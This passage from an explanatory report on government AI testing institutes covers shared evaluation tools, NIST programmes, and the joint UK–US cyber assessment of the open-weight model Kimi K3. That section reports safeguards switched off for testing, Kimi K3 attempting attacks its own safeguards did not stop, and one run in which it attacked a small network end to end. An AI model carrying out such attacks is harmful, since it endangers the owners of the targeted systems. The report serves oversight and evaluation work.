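The Network's members plan further guidance, particularly on agents. On 24 November the American centre asked for comments on a draft about uplift studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). *NIST benchmark reliability*, a submission from Princeton, urges NIST to treat reliability as a separate aim of testing, alongside accuracy.

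Demand for such guidance will probably grow soon. The companies that signed September's White House accord have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and want an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report. If each auditor chooses its own method, the committee will have little basis for comparing companies.

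### Shared software and withheld data

The Network recommends using established evaluation software, such as AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, instead of writing new programs for each test. Both tools send tasks to a model, handle errors, record the results and include many public benchmarks. An institute that receives another's Inspect files can rerun the test without guessing how the original program worked.

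However, shared software can cause institutes to make the same errors. If Inspect formatted one company's prompts badly, every institute that used it would underestimate that company's models by a similar amount, and their results would seem to confirm each other. For important results, it would be sensible for at least one institute to use different software.

NIST has also begun a programme called AITE that tests models on data it withholds from their developers. Anyone can volunteer a model that meets the technical requirements. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes four phases, starting with a few models and tasks and ending in continuous expansion. NIST warns against reading too much into the early results, which come from only a few datasets and tasks. AITE is open to AI models in general, so a government wouldn't necessarily learn anything about dangerous abilities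 from a good result.

### Two institutes test Kimi K3

The clearest example of a joint judgement is the British and American institutes' assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (unrelated to Singapore's Moonshot software). The company released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights for download by 27 July. The institutes published their findings on 23 July, when people could already use the model but the company could still, in principle, have withheld the weights.

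*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests, ExploitBench and The Last Ones. ExploitBench contains 41 browser flaws and gives a model credit for each stage of an attack, up to running arbitrary code on the target. UK AISI and CAISI ran The Last Ones with ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. They switched off the outer safeguards of the American models. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

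| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code | 0 of 41 | Not stated | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | Not stated | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

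The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models and ahead of GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for hacking in June. The first conclusion is well supported. Kimi K3 failed all 41 tasks, so if they are a fair sample, its success rate is probably below about 7%, while the leading models succeeded on nearly half.

The number of complete runs is weaker evidence. If Kimi K3 and a model with six complete runs were equally good, a gap at least that large would still occur about 6% of the time. Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is also less certain. Eight points on 41 tasks could be due to chance, although Kimi K3 also got further in the simulated network.

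The one complete run may be the most important result. It shows that Kimi K3 can attack a small, weakly defended network on its own once someone gives it access. Four closed models had already completed the range, but their developers can block customers who misuse them.

The institutes also placed Kimi K3 on a common scale with earlier models, using a method inspired by item response theory. On this scale,

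ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points / 400)

If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points below it has about a 9% chance. Kimi K3's position depends on ExploitBench alone, while other models' positions depend on several benchmarks. The way the company hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests the institutes could run, so they gave the model a wider interval.

The two institutes ran this evaluation together, so it shows that they can agree on tasks, settings and conclusions within a week, but not how close their scores would have been if they had worked separately. Ten runs each of The Last Ones would be too few to settle that. If a model has a 30% chance of completing each run, two identical laboratories would get numbers of completed runs that differ by at least three about 22% of the time.

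### Changes at the American centre

In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes this as part of a wider shift in approach. In 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. President Trump has ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI", which The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) presents as an attempt to improve the technology's public image.

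The changes of leadership probably matter more to the work. In April 2026 the centre lost its new director, Collin Burns, within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had him removed after realising he used to work for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as the centre's acting director.

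In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing reports on particular AI systems. The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research altogether. That seems too broad, because the centre put its name to the incident practices of 16 October and issued the draft on uplift studies in November. The halt appears to affect results but not guidance. This is still a serious loss, because outsiders need published results to check whether the centre follows its own advice.

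The centre has also moved closer to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report in The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department, the centre's parent, had shown the need for the change.

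Critics fear that political staff could alter the centre's findings to please the industry. Others argue that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, both of which would help given its budget of $10 million. In either case, publishing each result on a fixed timetable would help, because outsiders would notice when one was missing.

### Who gets to test first

In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* said the reason was that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every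 new frontier model. The administration wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners.

Anthropic didn't give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to a set of American organisations. The British government replied that AISI was still working closely with the US government and the companies, and that no country could deal with these risks alone.

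The administration reversed the request within weeks, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately confirmed this to Reuters, but AISI was testing the latest models again in October.

Letting one government test first could give it time to fix unknown flaws that the model might find in its networks, but it leaves the second tester less time. If the United States took the first 20 days of a 30-day window, AISI would have 10, too few for its slower tests. The institutes might also test different checkpoints, so a difference between their scores could come from further training. Testing at the same time would avoid both problems, but the United States couldn't then secure its systems before its partners received the model.

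### Open methods and secret questions

Outsiders can't easily check a test whose questions are private, but publishing questions about nerve agents could help someone make these weapons. The Canadian AI Safety Institute proposes "selective disclosure", in which evaluators would publish the purpose and method of a test but withhold dangerous datasets and details of successful jailbreaks.

The Kimi K3 assessment is close to this approach. Anyone can rerun ExploitBench, which is public, but outsiders have to trust the institutes' results on The Last Ones. The third joint exercise used public hacking benchmarks but withheld the names of the models, so outsiders couldn't repeat its results exactly. Withholding the names was reasonable for a study of methods, but would be much less reasonable for a result that affected a release.

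The White House's August framework for testing models' hacking ability is unpublished, so it falls well short of selective disclosure. Withholding the tasks would be easy to defend, but when the metrics are also secret, a company can say it passed without outsiders knowing what passing required.

Institutes could check each other's secret tests by exchanging questions in confidence, but this would increase the risk of leaks. If each institute independently had a 2% chance of leaking a set of questions in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 2% with one holder, 4% with two and 18% with all ten members of the Network. Sharing the most dangerous sets with only one or two partners would provide most of the benefit at much lower risk.

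An institute can also publish a hash of its question file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash reveals nothing useful about the questions. An auditor who later gets permission to see the file can use the hash to check that it is the same one the institute used, with no questions removed.
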